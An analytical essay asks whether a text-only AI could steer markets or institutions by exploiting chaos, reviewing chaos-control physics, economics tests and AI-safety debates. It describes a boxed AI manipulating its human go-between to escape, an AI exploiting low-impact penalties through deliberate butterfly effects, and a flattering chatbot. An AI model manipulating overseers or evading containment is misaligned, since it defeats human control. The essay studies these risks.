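# Can an AI that only writes text steer markets, crowds and institutions with small messages?

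## The question: can small messages steer human systems?

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed laws but two nearly identical starting states soon lead to quite different futures. The weather is the standard example. This sensitivity is popularly called the butterfly effect, after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who asked in *Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972) whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Physicists have since learned to steer some chaotic systems to a state of their choice with tiny, well-timed pushes. In human affairs, too, a rumour or a handful of votes sometimes seems to settle something large. People who study the risks of advanced AI have therefore wondered whether a machine that only writes could move markets, elections or institutions towards a chosen end by picking its words well.

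The extreme version of the idea is a story about a powerful AI that someone has put "in a box". The forum reference entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* defines this as isolating an AI from the world except for limited communication with a human go-between. In the story, the AI says something that makes the go-between use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they talk to. That starts a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that could kill everyone.

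Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson retell the story in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They think chaos theory makes the story ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain one thing will interact with another whose future no intelligence could predict. They also admit that they never found the story in writing and rely on "oral tradition", and that few people's worries about AI depend on it. But a less fanciful problem with the same structure arises as soon as anyone tries to define an AI system that leaves the world mostly alone.

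### Low-impact AI and the butterfly effect

A low-impact AI is a hypothetical system that does its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that a powerful AI might alter the world drastically in pursuit of its goals, and that designers hope to give it an incentive to avoid such changes simply because they are large. Designers would then not need a complete list of the things people care about. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of painting all cars pink. A low-impact AI should do this without self-replicating paint machinery that keeps replicating after the last car is painted.

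The obvious way to build such a system is to score it on its task and subtract a penalty for everything else it changes, but every action causes changes that spread. One contributor to the forum thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* gave the example of turning on a computer. Its heat moves air molecules, which alters later weather, and as a result people do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Another contributor concluded that no action is literally low-impact.

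If so, the penalty doesn't affect what the AI chooses. Suppose every option, including doing nothing, already carries the maximum penalty. Subtracting it lowers every score by the same amount, so the AI ranks its options as it would with no penalty. Arbital adds that an AI with a crude picture of the world might believe that most of its actions affect very little, and so behave modestly during training. It would stop behaving modestly once it learned enough physics to see that its actions affect everything.

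Designers would therefore like to treat the distant, tangled consequences as noise. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue for this with the example of an AI that cooks breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The effect is enormous, but they would not count it as high impact, because many other small things could have swung an election that close. They think impact should be measured by the change that someone could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was on.

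People reason this way all the time, and some philosophers defend it. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts that we can't predict most consequences of any act. She argues that in simple cases, where we have no reason to think the unforeseeable effects favour one option over another, we may treat them as evenly matched and choose based on the effects we can foresee.

All of this assumes that nobody can predict the consequences. An agent that could predict them, even roughly, could choose among them. Arbital calls one form of this danger "chaotic permissiveness". Any action rearranges the atoms in the atmosphere, so an AI penalized for rearranging them incurs the full penalty whatever it does and, as Arbital puts it, "you might as well have them end up somewhere you want". The AI would incur no greater penalty for causing a hurricane deliberately than for causing one by accident.

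If the penalty exempts butterfly effects instead of counting them all, the AI might have a reason to cause them deliberately. The contributor who denied that low-impact actions exist also pointed this out in the thread on impact measures. A participant in another forum discussion said that AI systems, unlike humans, could cause butterfly effects on purpose and channel their influence through them. A person who takes a new route to work may change who is alive in a hundred years, but has no way to use that fact.

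If the cook knows that apricots at breakfast will turn the vote, serving them amounts to choosing the winner, even though the meal and the voter are the same as when the cook doesn't know. Armstrong and Levinstein partly anticipate this by comparing the probability of each outcome with the AI on and with it off. An AI that cannot predict an outcome will assign it similar probabilities in both cases and incur little penalty, while an AI that can aim at the outcome will assign it more different probabilities and incur a larger penalty. The penalty therefore depends on what the AI can foresee. Arbital objects that an AI can cause harm it did not foresee, and that by this reasoning it would be all right to release a poison as long as one did not know who would get hurt.

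How serious this loophole is depends on how well any agent can actually foresee the remote effects of a small act. If no agent can foresee them, the exemption is harmless.

### Sensitivity, known direction and steering

People often treat three separate claims as one when they talk about butterfly effects. An ordinary example shows the difference. As a woman leaves work, a colleague stops her to mention the next morning's meeting. The one-minute delay makes her miss her train, and on the next one she happens to sit beside an old classmate, who tells her about a job.

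The weakest claim is sensitivity, which means that the remark made some difference. Without it she would have caught the earlier train, and her evening and perhaps her career would have gone differently. This can be true even if nobody knew it. A stronger claim is known direction, which means that the speaker could have told beforehand that the minute would push her towards the classmate and the job. The strongest claim is steering, or control, which means that the speaker wanted her in that job by the spring, chose the words for that purpose, and could bring about that outcome and keep it in place.

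Sensitivity does not support the other two. Lorenz said near the start of his talk that if a flap can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, such disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change their order. The same applies to the minute at the door. Such delays may make colleagues miss useful acquaintances as often as meet them.

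Even sensitivity is hard to establish in a particular case. As Lorenz observed, anyone who disturbs the atmosphere will never learn what it would have done undisturbed. He and his colleagues got round this by running pairs of computer simulations from slightly different starting points and comparing them. We can't rerun history, so any account of how one message brought down a bank is partly a guess about what would have happened if nobody had sent it.

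The mathematician John D. Cook writes of an "other butterfly effect", by which he means that most small disturbances have little effect, and that a system can be sensitive in particular ways under particular circumstances while withstanding large disturbances elsewhere. His post gives no evidence for this, though a reader asked for some. The claim is doubtful for physical chaos, where nearly every small difference grows. It is easier to believe about human affairs, because people correct for disturbances. A colleague who misses her train one day is still at her desk at nine the next morning. This tendency of a system to undo a disturbance is called damping, and a good deal of organized life, such as timetables, deadlines and second signatures, exists to provide it.

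The direction of a small change's effects gets harder to know the further ahead one looks, and eventually can't be known. Anyone with a timetable can foresee that a minute's delay will make her miss the train. It is harder to foresee where she will sit on the next one, and harder still to foresee what the classmate will say. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly uncertainty grows in a simple mechanical case. Each time the ball strikes one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply it by roughly 244 million, which is enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of the bumper. Measuring the ball five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce.

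A long chain of conversations is similarly hard to predict, though it doesn't follow such an exact law. Suppose a very shrewd agent could predict each step correctly nine times in ten, and each step depended on the one before. Ten steps would go as planned about 35 percent of the time, and twenty about 12 percent. The tone-of-voice story requires many steps, and the AI acts only at the start.

Steering a system does not require anyone to foresee its whole path. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a controller can hold a chaotic system on course only if it can make inputs of the same kind as the disturbances the system amplifies, and makes them before the error grows too large. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but the inputs need adjusting every day. Likewise, to get the colleague into the new job, the speaker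 at the door would have to find out whether she met the classmate, persuade her if she hesitated, and step in again when her present employer offered more money. A single remark is not enough, because steering requires feedback, which means observing the result of one input before choosing the next.

Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) debated this question. One proposed calling chaotic systems steerable systems, because anyone who knows the dynamics and the present state can direct them with an arbitrarily weak influence. Another agreed, "but only with ongoing intervention", because a chaotic system soon departs from the intended course once the controller loses touch with it. A further difficulty was that the world contains other controllers. People with quicker feedback can cancel a small push with far less intelligence than it took to design,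 and they can make themselves harder to predict by deciding some things at random.

After this exchange, chaos remains a good argument against the story of a boxed AI that steers events with a single remark, but a poor one against a patient agent in regular contact with the people it wants to move. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the ball's unpredictability does not show where a player's skill must stop. Heninger partly concedes this by saying that good players avoid the chaotic parts of the table and work on the parts they can predict. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* goes further, arguing that if unpredictable systems defeated planning, they would defeat human planning too, yet people routinely plan successfully by going around the chaos or suppressing it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes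 a clever machine harmless, but it does not support the story, because the AI there succeeds by predicting the chaotic system rather than by avoiding or suppressing the chaos.

So we learn very little about who can control a human system from the fact that it is sensitive. For each way a message or a trade might influence people, we need to know how much they amplify it, whether anyone can choose the direction of the effect in advance, and how long the effect lasts before damping removes it.

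### Text-only agents

A text-only agent is an AI system that affects the world only through what people or programs do with the words it writes. It has no body, money, vote or office, so it cannot buy a share, sign a contract or dismiss anyone itself.

Limiting an AI to text is less of a restriction than it sounds. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, whom they name Alice. Its makers hope to get new technology from it through her, so Alice will do many things she does not fully understand. They write that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs. An AI that can affect nothing is safe but useless, and any channel wide enough to make it useful is also wide enough for it to do harm. Armstrong and Levinstein run into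 the same problem with a design that blocks every influence the AI might have except the content of its message, which they warn can still be very dangerous.

A text-only agent acts through its readers, relying on their money, votes and authority, and on the trust other people place in them. If readers repeat a message, act on it and prompt others to act, its total effect may be much larger than its effect on the first reader. This is called amplification, and people, machines or rules, rather than the author, pass the message on and add to its effect.

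*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the same supplement, gives some early examples. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded its return, which surprised several of the company's researchers. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as a sign of what a system could do if it were really trying. They may be right, but in both cases a small input had a large effect that nobody was aiming for, so neither shows that the direction of the effect could have been predicted. In a third example, language models did have an aim, and it took very few steps to reach it. They planned a storytelling event and invited people to it.

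Yudkowsky's own demonstration is similarly short. Playing a boxed AI in a private chat, he bet the person playing the gatekeeper that he could talk his way out, and he won. One bet between two humans is weak evidence of how often this would work. Still, the demonstration meets the conditions for steering far better than the tone-of-voice story does, because Yudkowsky was trying to change a single decision by a single reader and could see from each reply how his last argument had gone before he chose the next.

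The agent also can't see the effects of its messages directly. It learns about them only through text, from a user who comes back or a document that someone lets it read. A boxed AI with one go-between may never find out what happened. A system that follows the news and talks with millions of people could compare what it said in the morning with what happened by the afternoon, if its operators let it keep track.

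## How chaotic physical systems are steered

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion by making small, well-timed changes to a single adjustable quantity, such as a voltage or the setting of a valve. Their method, which physicists call OGY after their initials, makes use of chaos, which experimenters had long regarded as something to keep out of their equipment.

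### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but its possible motions include infinitely many cycles that it would repeat for ever if it were exactly on one. These cycles are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows until the system has left the cycle. Without control, the system sooner or later comes very close to each of them. The controller has to wait until the system is near the right cycle and then keep it there with small corrections, as a juggler keeps a broom upright on a fingertip with small movements of the hand.

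The controller first records the system running freely and searches the record for stretches that nearly repeat, which reveal the unstable cycles. It picks the cycle that best suits the purpose and measures how fast small deviations from that cycle grow and how far the cycle shifts when it turns the knob slightly. It then waits until the system happens to come close to the cycle, and turns the knob just enough for the next pass to land on the cycle or on a path leading into it. It makes a fresh correction at every pass after that. The controller does not need the system's equations, because all the numbers come from the record of past behaviour.

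Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the procedure on the logistic map, a one-line rule that biologists have used as a crude model of an animal population:

x′ = r x(1 − x)

Here x is the present value, between 0 and 1, x′ is the next value, and r is the adjustable parameter. At r = 3.8 the sequence of values is chaotic. The rule's simplest cycle is a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Setting x′ equal to x gives x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737.

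The slope of the rule at the fixed point is −1.8, so a value slightly above the fixed point is followed by one below it that is 1.8 times as far away. If nobody interferes, a starting value of 0.740 is followed by 0.731, 0.747, 0.718, 0.769 and 0.675.

Changing r also moves the next value, by about 0.194 times the change. To land on the fixed point, the controller makes the two effects cancel:

−1.8 × (deviation of x) + 0.194 × (change in r) = 0

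The change in r must therefore be about 9.3 times the deviation. At 0.740 the deviation is 0.0032, so the controller raises r by 0.029 for one step. The next value falls within 0.0001 of the fixed point, so the next correction is smaller than 0.001, and the controller can keep the system there with very small changes in r.

Suppose the controller can change r by at most 0.05. The correction then works only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point, and the rest of the time the controller has to leave r alone and wait. If x visited all parts of its range (roughly 0.18 to 0.95) equally often, it would come this close about once in 70 steps. Boccaletti and colleagues show that for rules of this kind the average wait is inversely proportional to the largest change allowed, so halving that limit roughly doubles the wait.

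That trade of strength for time stops working when there is too much noise. Ott and colleagues added random disturbances to a simulation of a similar two-variable system and ran it for 1,500 steps. The system stayed near the chosen point except for occasional bursts of chaos, when a disturbance knocked it out of the controller's reach. The controller then had to wait for the system to come back. Weaker noise produced fewer bursts, and disturbances that always stay below a certain size cause none.

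The controller is also limited to motions that the system already has. Ott and colleagues did not try to create very different cycles, since small pushes can't do that. A chaotic system still offers a wide choice of cycles, whereas a small push to a system that has settled into a stable cycle only shifts that cycle a little. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article with the same title as the original paper, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output is a weighted average of the outputs of its unstable cycles, so some cycles must do better than the chaotic motion, and an engineer could hold the reactor on one of those.

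The method soon worked outside simulations. Boccaletti and colleagues list experiments on a metal ribbon that bends in a magnetic field, an electronic circuit, a laser and an oscillating chemical reaction. Researchers also tried various chaos-control techniques on a rabbit's heart and a slice of brain tissue. Nearly all of these systems were small and enclosed, and had a control that only the experimenters adjusted.

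### Targeting

Waiting for the system to drift into the window can take too long. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), Troy Shinbrot and colleagues proposed a faster method, which physicists call targeting. Chaos magnifies small differences, so a controller who can calculate how a difference will grow can choose a push that brings the system to the target quickly.

The logistic map shows how small a push can steer a chaotic system. Starting from x = 0.3 with r = 3.8, x reaches 0.566 after nine steps. If the controller raises r to 3.8225 for the first step only, the ninth value is 0.737, and the OGY corrections can take over. The push changes r by 0.6 percent and the first value of x by less than 0.005, and the map's instability amplifies that difference over the remaining steps.

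The push has to be accurate, however, because an error of 0.001 in r would shift the ninth value by about 0.014, well outside the window. Targeting therefore requires a model that stays accurate all the way to the target, whereas the OGY correction needs one that is accurate for a single step near the fixed point. A controller that observes the system along the way and adjusts the course can use a less accurate model.

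With a good model, targeting can greatly shorten the time a chaotic system takes to reach a chosen state. In a simulation described in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting brought a system near the chosen state in about ten units of time, when it would typically have taken ten billion by itself. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first success in a physical experiment in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (1992). *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves more generally that small changes to a system's parameters can steer it from a chaotic set to any state near that set, provided the parameters satisfy a technical condition on the directions in which they can move the system.

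NASA had already done something similar. According to Ott, its scientists wanted a spacecraft to meet a comet in 1985 but could not cheaply launch a new one. They had an old probe with a little fuel left, and the combined gravity of the Earth and Moon makes the motion of such a probe chaotic. They found a complicated route that the remaining fuel could cover, ending with a pass close to the Moon's surface that flung the probe towards the comet. This is about as favourable a case as exists, because astronomers know the laws of gravity almost perfectly, there is very little noise, and nothing acts to oppose the steering.

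### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere is much harder to steer, and so far researchers have tried mostly in simulations. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used the three-variable model in which Lorenz found chaos in 1963. The model's state circles within one of two regions, shaped like the wings of a butterfly, and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it in one wing.

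They ran one copy of the model as "nature" and hid its true state from the controller, which received measurements with random errors every eight time steps. (One circuit of a wing takes about 75 steps.) After each measurement, the controller updated three slightly different estimates of the state and ran them forward for about four circuits. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction of the pushes by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that stayed on the same wing.

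A run counted as a success if nature stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps, or roughly a hundred circuits. Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs with each size of push:

| Size of each push | Share of the distance the state moves in one step | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 5% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 33 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 124% | 21 |

Pushes of 0.03 to 0.05 worked almost every time, although they were only 2 to 4 percent of the typical measurement error. Larger pushes worked less well. Pushes in random directions were ineffective, so the controller's success depended on knowing which way to push. Control also got worse when Miyoshi and Sun left out the pushes that had failed to prevent a crossing, which suggests that the effects of those pushes had been adding up.

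The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits, because a weak push needs time to grow before it can prevent a crossing. The controller also had two advantages that forecasters of real weather lack: its forecasts came from exactly the same equations as nature, and nothing but the controller disturbed nature.

Later studies made steering easier or moved to larger models. Yohei Sawada's method in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) needed smaller pushes than Miyoshi and Sun's for the same length of forecast, and it worked with forecasts too short for theirs. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme values in a larger model that the controller could only partly observe. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction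 and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) reports a test in which regular pushes prevented violent bursts in a simulated turbulent fluid. The pushes never carried more than about half a percent of the flow's energy.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, a program made a one-hour forecast and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The places it chose were about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre, upwind of the most active thunderstorms. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that restricted the program to the fewest places.

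Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the sea surface estimated that around 100,000 would be needed. But each was still a large push, removing about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air, which corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea beneath by a quarter to a half. The place to intervene also changed from hour to hour. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could carry this out, and they did not measure how often it would succeed. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), which also proposes diverting dangerous weather with small pushes, acknowledges that searching a full model of the atmosphere for the best time, place and size of push is computationally impractical.

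Miyoshi has since generalised the theory. *Taming the Butterfly* (2026), an announcement from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where he works, describes forecasting and steering as mathematical counterparts. A forecaster uses observations to bring a model closer to nature, while a controller uses interventions to bring nature closer to a chosen run of the model. The announcement mentions economics as a possible application, but that would depend on whether economies are chaotic in the relevant sense.

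Forecasters keep a model in line with the real atmosphere by adjusting the model all over the globe, but nobody can adjust the atmosphere itself that way. In *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, Sawada (2026) therefore tested control limited to a small region. He simulated a chaotic pattern on a square and tried to make it follow a chosen course. He succeeded with enough strong pushes spread over the whole square. When he applied the same pushes only within a patch covering less than half a percent of the area, the error in the patch shrank for a few steps and then grew rapidly, because disturbances kept flowing in from outside.

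Sawada derives an approximate formula for how long such local control lasts. The time depends on the logarithm of the controller's strength, so making a strong controller ten times stronger adds only about as much time as errors outside the region take to grow tenfold. Control lasts longer if the chosen course differs from the natural one only inside the region, but it still eventually fails, and Sawada concludes that the controller must keep switching to new targets. These limits may be acceptable to someone who wants one storm to miss one city, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to permanently fix the course of one part of a large, connected system.

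### How much information control requires

A controller has to keep observing the system because the instability keeps adding uncertainty. Control theorists have worked out the minimum rate at which it needs information. Suppose the controller of the logistic map knows only that x lies somewhere in a short interval around the fixed point. After one step that interval is 1.8 times as long, so without new observations the controller soon loses track of x. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether x lies in the upper or lower half, cuts the interval to 0.9 times its original length, so one answer per step is enough in principle.

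The general result is the data-rate theorem. In each direction in which deviations grow, they are multiplied by some factor at each step. The channel through which the controller observes the system must carry more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these factors. For the logistic map at its fixed point, the sum is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Six yes-or-no answers every seven steps would just suffice, because seven steps stretch the interval about 61 times and six answers divide it by 64. Five answers would be too few for any controller. The theorem gives the minimum for ideal conditions, and noise or a limit on the size of the pushes raises it.

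Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related bound in 2000 on how much uncertainty about a system's state, measured in bits, a controller can remove with a single action. A controller that first observes the system can remove at most as much as the best blind action could, plus the number of bits it has learned about the state. Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to any of eight positions, and the controller can only rotate it. Rotating it blindly leaves all eight positions equally likely. If the controller first learns which half the pointer is in, which is one bit, it can move the pointer into a chosen half, but it can't narrow the position down to fewer than four.

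A strong enough intervention can end chaos without anyone observing the system. Boccaletti and colleagues point out that lowering the logistic map's r from 3.8 to 2.0 would eliminate its chaos. Every starting value between 0 and 1 would then settle at 0.5. But that changes the whole system. Small pushes leave the map unstable, so a controller limited to them needs information about the map's current state.

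### The dispute over pinball

Heninger's pinball calculation started an argument over whether chaos limits what a very intelligent machine could control. In the calculation, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Two balls on slightly different paths strike a round disk at slightly different angles, and by the next disk the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks (5 centimetres) and R is their radius (2 centimetres). Once the launch is accurate to the width of an atom, better instruments would not help, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position would make the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could keep the ball among the disks for more than twelve bounces.

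Critics on the forum where he also posted the piece accepted his arithmetic but not his conclusion. The calculation assumes that the player touches the ball only once, at launch. A player who could nudge it between bounces would need to predict only the next bounce and correct the error before it grew. The critics added that speed, foresight and strength can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts very quickly can manage with crude predictions and weak pushes. Their example was fusion reactors, where fast automatic adjustments hold in place a hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. An even simpler device keeps a pendulum balanced upside down by vibrating its pivot rapidly, with no observation at all.

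The data-rate theorem clarifies the disagreement. The error grows fivefold at each bounce, so controlling the ball takes about 2.3 bits of information per bounce. To determine twelve bounces in advance, a player needs about 28 bits of precision in a single shot, which is the most physics allows. A player who nudges the ball also needs about 28 bits over twelve bounces, but can gather them two or three at a time and continue past the twelfth.

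The critics are therefore right that a limit on prediction isn't by itself a limit on control. But they understate the difficulty when they say that control needs only short forecasts. Short forecasts are enough for a controller that holds a system near an unstable cycle and can correct it at every step. Miyoshi and Sun's controller, whose pushes were weak compared with the motion it had to redirect, failed unless its forecasts reached several circuits ahead.

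The reply that steering requires ongoing intervention is also correct. Heninger's limit applies in full to a player who launches the ball and walks away. It also applies to any player, however intelligent, who can nudge the ball only once every twelve bounces.

### Five conditions for steering

The experiments and theorems suggest that a controller must meet five conditions to steer a chaotic system with small pushes. The logistic map, with r = 3.8 and pushes of at most 0.05, gives a rough idea of how strict each condition is.

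1. The controller needs a model of how the system responds to a push. It can learn one from past records, but only if the system still behaves as it did then. If r drifted to 3.9 unnoticed, the fixed point would move to 0.744, outside the window around its old position.

2. The controller must observe the system often enough to keep up with the growth of errors, and soon enough to act on what it sees. An accurate report that arrives ten steps late describes a deviation that has since grown more than three-hundredfold, or has already carried the system away.

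3. It needs repeated access. If the controller brings x within 0.0001 of the fixed point and then misses seven steps, the deviation grows to about 0.006, and the controller can no longer correct it in one step.

4. Its pushes must be stronger than the noise, with something to spare, because the system amplifies each disturbance before the controller can answer it. The largest push moves x by about 0.01. Disturbances only a little over half that size are enough to drive x out of the window.

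5. Nobody else may be opposing it effectively. The system amplifies an opponent's pushes just as readily as the controller's. An opponent who can change r by 0.03 at every step can dislodge x from the fixed point, even though the controller can change r by 0.05. The opponent doesn't need a target of its own, and has an easier task than the controller because almost any other state will do.

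## Are economies and societies chaotic, and how far can they be predicted?

The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke works best on low-dimensional chaos, which involves only a few variables. If prices or national output moved in this way, a controller might hold the economy on a good cycle with small corrections. Economists began searching their data for such chaos in the 1980s, and interest grew after the stock market crash of October 1987. *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (Hsieh, 1991) linked this interest to the fact that large market moves happen more often than a bell curve would predict, and chaos was a popular explanation for this.

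### Tests for chaos in economic data

The best-known test, BDS, is named after its inventors, Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman. It takes short runs of consecutive observations, such as three weekly returns on a share index, and counts how often two runs nearly match. Suppose two single returns lie within a chosen distance of each other 30 percent of the time. If the weekly returns were independent, two runs of three would match 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. If they match 5 percent of the time, the returns are not independent.

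Market returns can fail a test of independence without being chaotic. Markets go through calm and turbulent spells. In a calm spell all returns are small, so runs of returns match more often than they would if returns were independent, even if nobody can tell whether the next return will be a gain or a loss. Hsieh found strong evidence against independence in weekly American stock returns, but attributed it to partly predictable changes in volatility rather than to chaos.

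A more direct test estimates the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. Researchers fit a flexible formula, usually a small neural network, that calculates each value from the ones before it. They use the formula's slopes to calculate how much a small gap would grow or shrink at each step, then average this over the whole record. For the logistic map at r = 3.8, a small gap grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. A positive exponent in a series that stays within bounds is the usual working definition of chaos.

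The review *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* (Barnett and Serletis, 1998; published in a journal in 2000) describes a blind competition between tests for nonlinearity and chaos. Barnett and an assistant emailed simulated series to specialists without telling them what rule had produced each one. The Lyapunov test gave the right answer for all five series, with either 380 or 2,000 observations. The BDS test gave ambiguous results for three of the five short series but was right about all the long ones. However, the only chaotic series came from a simple rule with no noise, which is the easiest case.

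Real economies are noisy, and some of the noise affects later events as well as the record. A strike or a bad harvest changes the next price and everything that follows from it, while a clerk's error in writing down a price affects only one entry. Barnett and Serletis say that enough noise of the kind that affects later events makes it difficult and perhaps impossible to distinguish chaos in many variables from pure randomness.

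Economic records are also short. An older test estimates the dimension of a system, roughly the number of variables needed to describe its motion. The physicist David Ruelle warned that such an estimate is credible only if it is well below twice the base-10 logarithm of the number of observations. Two economists found a dimension between six and seven in about 3,000 daily gold and silver prices, which is too close to Ruelle's limit of about seven for that many prices. Detecting a dimension of ten would take far more than 100,000 observations, and collecting even 100,000 monthly figures would take over 8,000 years. The longer the record, the less likely it is that the economy worked the same way throughout.

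The published results conflict. In 1988, Barnett and a co-author reported chaos in measures of the American money supply, but other economists disputed the finding. A study that used a few hundred monthly observations of seven black-market exchange rates in Eastern Europe found signs of chaos in two, the Russian rouble and the East German mark. Researchers who used tens of thousands of observations of share indices, taken seconds or minutes apart, found clear evidence that the observations were not independent of one another, but no low-dimensional chaos.

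Even a reliable finding of chaos would not show where the chaos came from. A frost can raise the price of orange juice, so a price might vary chaotically only because the weather does. Barnett and Serletis conclude that nobody had tested for chaos arising within the economy itself, and that economists had no good grounds to assert it or rule it out.

There is little sign that anyone has since exploited chaos in markets. Van Nostrand and Altair checked a list of claimed applications of chaos theory and found that the theory had greatly influenced weather forecasting. In finance, they found no evidence that forecasting methods for chaotic systems had succeeded at Deutsche Bank, where George Sugihara, a pioneer of those methods, worked for a time. They admit that a trader with a profitable method would probably keep it secret.

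The best evidence of chaos among people may come from road traffic. According to AI Impacts, traffic behaves somewhat like a fluid, and its flow can vary chaotically. Engineers try to design roads to prevent this.

### Toy economies that can be controlled

Theorists have had more success with model economies. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (Das and Yorke, 2018) describes an economy by a single number x between 0 and 1, which represents its growth rate. When x is below 0.7, next year's value is 1.3 times this year's. Above 0.7 the economy overheats, and each further increase in x lowers next year's value by three times as much. A growth rate of 0.7 is followed by 0.91 and then 0.28, which counts as a crash because it is below 0.5.

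Das and Yorke then let outside events shift growth by up to 0.05 a year, while a government can shift it by only 0.04. Because the government acts after seeing each year's disturbance, it can still prevent crashes indefinitely by keeping x within three narrow ranges, at about 0.57 to 0.61, 0.74 to 0.75, and 0.80 to 0.81. From 0.75, the economy would move to 0.76 if left alone. A disturbance might take it to 0.81, where a tiny correction is enough, or to 0.71, from which the government can lift it to 0.74. In their simulation, average growth was 0.59 with disturbances timed to make crashes worse, and 0.72 once the government intervened.

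This is an exception to the rule that a controller's pushes must be stronger than the noise, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the disturbances. But the government can only avoid crashes, not make growth follow a chosen path, because the disturbances largely determine which of the three ranges x visits next. The government also needs to know the economy's rule exactly, and if the government's limit falls below about 0.036, it cannot guarantee safety from any starting point.

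Finer control appears possible in other models. Alexeeva, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Time-delay control for stabilization of the Shapovalov mid-size firm model*, simulated a firm with three variables: loans, capital and number of employees. Their controller compares the firm's present state with its state at the same point in previous cycles and adjusts the firm in proportion to the difference. Once the firm repeats the cycle exactly, the difference is zero and the adjustments stop. The method turned chaotic motion into a regular cycle, and Alexeeva and colleagues conclude that decision-makers could choose the cycle they prefer. But the firm's equations are nearly the same as those of Lorenz's 1963 model, and the simulation also uses his numbers, so the result provides very little evidence about firms.

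Akhmet, Akhmetova and Fen (2015) find in *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* that chaos in one model economy spreads to others connected to it, and that controlling the first also calms the rest. They suggest that a policy-maker could regulate a whole chain of economies cheaply by finding the one that is easy to control. However, a policy-maker could not control the source if the chaos came from the weather.

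All these authors chose rules that produce chaos and gave the controller a lever that works. Their models prove that an economy can be both chaotic and controllable, but they are not evidence that any real economy follows such rules or that a finance minister has such a lever.

A model can also mislead when it is nearly right. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, give the example of Hurricane Sandy. Seven to ten days ahead, a European weather model correctly forecast that the storm would hit New York, while an American one forecast that it would head out to sea. The difference came mainly from how the two models represented the atmosphere. Nabergall and colleagues reject the general claim that the slightest error in a nonlinear model makes its forecasts useless, and say that modellers have to check case by case. Weather forecasters can check their models every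 day, and the laws of physics they rely on stay the same. Economists have fewer chances to check, and their laws are less certain.

### People respond to forecasts and to control

Markets, unlike hurricanes, can change in response to forecasts about them. If investors learn that a share usually rises on Fridays, they will buy it on Thursday, and the Friday rise will disappear. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because a pattern that someone can profit from tends to vanish when people find it. This obstacle is different from chaos, and better measurements do not remove it. A published forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more or less likely.

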